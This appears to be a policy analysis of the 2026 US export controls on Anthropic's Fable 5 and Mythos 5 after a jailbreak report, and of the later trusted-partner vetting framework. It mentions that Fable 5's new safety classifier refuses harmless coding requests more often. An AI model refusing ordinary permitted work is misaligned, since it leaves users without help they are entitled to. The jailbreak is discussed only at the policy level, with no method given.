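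David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. According to his account, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

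Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak added. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but its claims are specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check. The company added that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that a government that withdrew models over findings like this one would therefore stop new releases across the industry.

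In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Others suspected retaliation, because the administration was still fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

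S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, does the technical assessment of models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of Fable 5's original defenses than the directive implied.

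### Export control is not classification

The Commerce Department could not have classified Fable 5, because the government neither owned nor controlled it. But export law applies no matter who owns or made an item. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the goods and technical knowledge that American companies may send abroad.

According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

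The letter covered both sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Chipmakers have long followed the second restriction, known as the "deemed export" rule, with their foreign staff. Because of this rule, the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco.

Classified handling would have excluded nearly all Americans and admitted only the few with a clearance and a need-to-know. The directive based eligibility on nationality, regardless of what a person needed the model for. It left every American citizen eligible, whatever their job or criminal record, but excluded an engineer from an allied country who worked on making the model safer.

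Lawyers disagree about whether the regulations allow this. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things Commerce might control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when someone uses the model, so a control on weights would reach only foreign employees and not ordinary customers.
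- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Some answers might qualify, but most would not.
- **Any use of the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not reach it.

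The directive took the third and broadest course. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that answering a question "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or code. In 2016 the export control agency wrote that theoretical access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule exempts that version. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

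### The weights stayed where they were

The dispute was about what a customer might persuade the model to do, and neither side suggested that anyone had tried to steal the model's weights. The directive would have required a license to send the weights abroad or show them to a foreign employee. It set no standard for the buildings, networks or machines that held them, so they were probably no harder to steal on June 13 than on June 11.

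The episode therefore doesn't show whether a company can run a popular model while letting almost nobody access its weights. The remedy also did not protect the weights, because a thief could run them without the new classifier.

The episode showed an advantage of keeping the weights on a company's own servers. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide in one evening, which nobody could have done with an open model.

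### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

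The letter restricted access by organization instead of by individual. Officials had to judge about a hundred organizations, and each one could then decide which of its employees used the model. This is workable, and it is roughly how Anthropic had run Project Glasswing before the government stepped in. It also dropped the distinction between foreigners and Americans that had caused the shutdown, since a foreigner at an approved company could now use the stronger version while an American at home could use neither version.

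Fable 5 had too many users for a list, so Anthropic instead trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier checks the request, not the sender, so it works equally well for a thousand users or 100 million, but Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a license, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Alongside the new classifier, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It was still working with the government to return Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

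Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If officials had used this scale in June, the two sides could have argued about specific criteria instead of whether the jailbreak was serious. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right.

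### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's next model raised the same concerns before release. Axios reported on June 25 in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. No administration had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple vetting process in which OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback.

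OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's tests had put the model below its own threshold for critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that after the administration agreed to a wider launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

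Both companies' arrangements resemble a plan that President Trump had signed on June 2. The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework with these steps:

1. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the result makes it a "covered frontier model".
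3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public.

The order sets no length for the partners' head start. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave its partners a 13-day head start, as OpenAI did, the public would wait 43 days. Leading companies now release a model about every two months, so by then the next model could be less than three weeks from release. A developer could still release as often as before by testing one model while selling another, but its customers would always be about six weeks behind.

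The partner list resembles a compartment in that someone decides that an organization's job justifies early access, but a compartment operates under published rules about who may create it and why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves a place. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centers do the technical assessment and a standards agency publish the criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says a place on the list may be one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

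### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. If that is right, the review will skip some models whose release no government can reverse, because anyone can download the weights. The reason for the exemption may be that cheaper open models are probably less capable.

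Keeping the AI review framework secret helps large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted in September that most of the companies that had read the rules were large, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text released. Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and show attackers what officials worry about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

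Duball reported on September 30, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed a White House statement on independent audits and internal controls. The statement did not replace the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's open questions include whether companies may still share their models with other governments.

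### Nuclear weapons, or licensing

CIA Director John Ratcliffe gave a speech in Washington on June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls. The prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), calls frontier models' abilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", a comparison Ratcliffe drew from conversations with the president's advisers.

American policy that week did not treat the models like bombs. Fable 5 went back on sale to the public the next day, with filters. Ratcliffe also used the speech to argue for faster adoption. The CIA had often needed three years or more to buy and approve a new technology, and it now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. The comparison shows how seriously senior officials take these models, but not how they want to handle them.

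Critics argued that the government was licensing models without admitting it. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department stopped the sale of a model, and two weeks after that OpenAI asked for approval of each customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that its author's early prediction of an involuntary approval system had come true. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told *Fortune* that the government was turning old legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

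The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, warns that without published rules, an administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's went on sale. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic agrees, and its chief executive had called for such a power, with outside assessments and protection against favoritism, days before the directive arrived.

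Kessler gave the critics some support. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A company that expects a letter like the June 12 one if it declines the voluntary process has a strong reason to volunteer.

Several members of Congress have tried to replace private letters with a public process. According to the news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.
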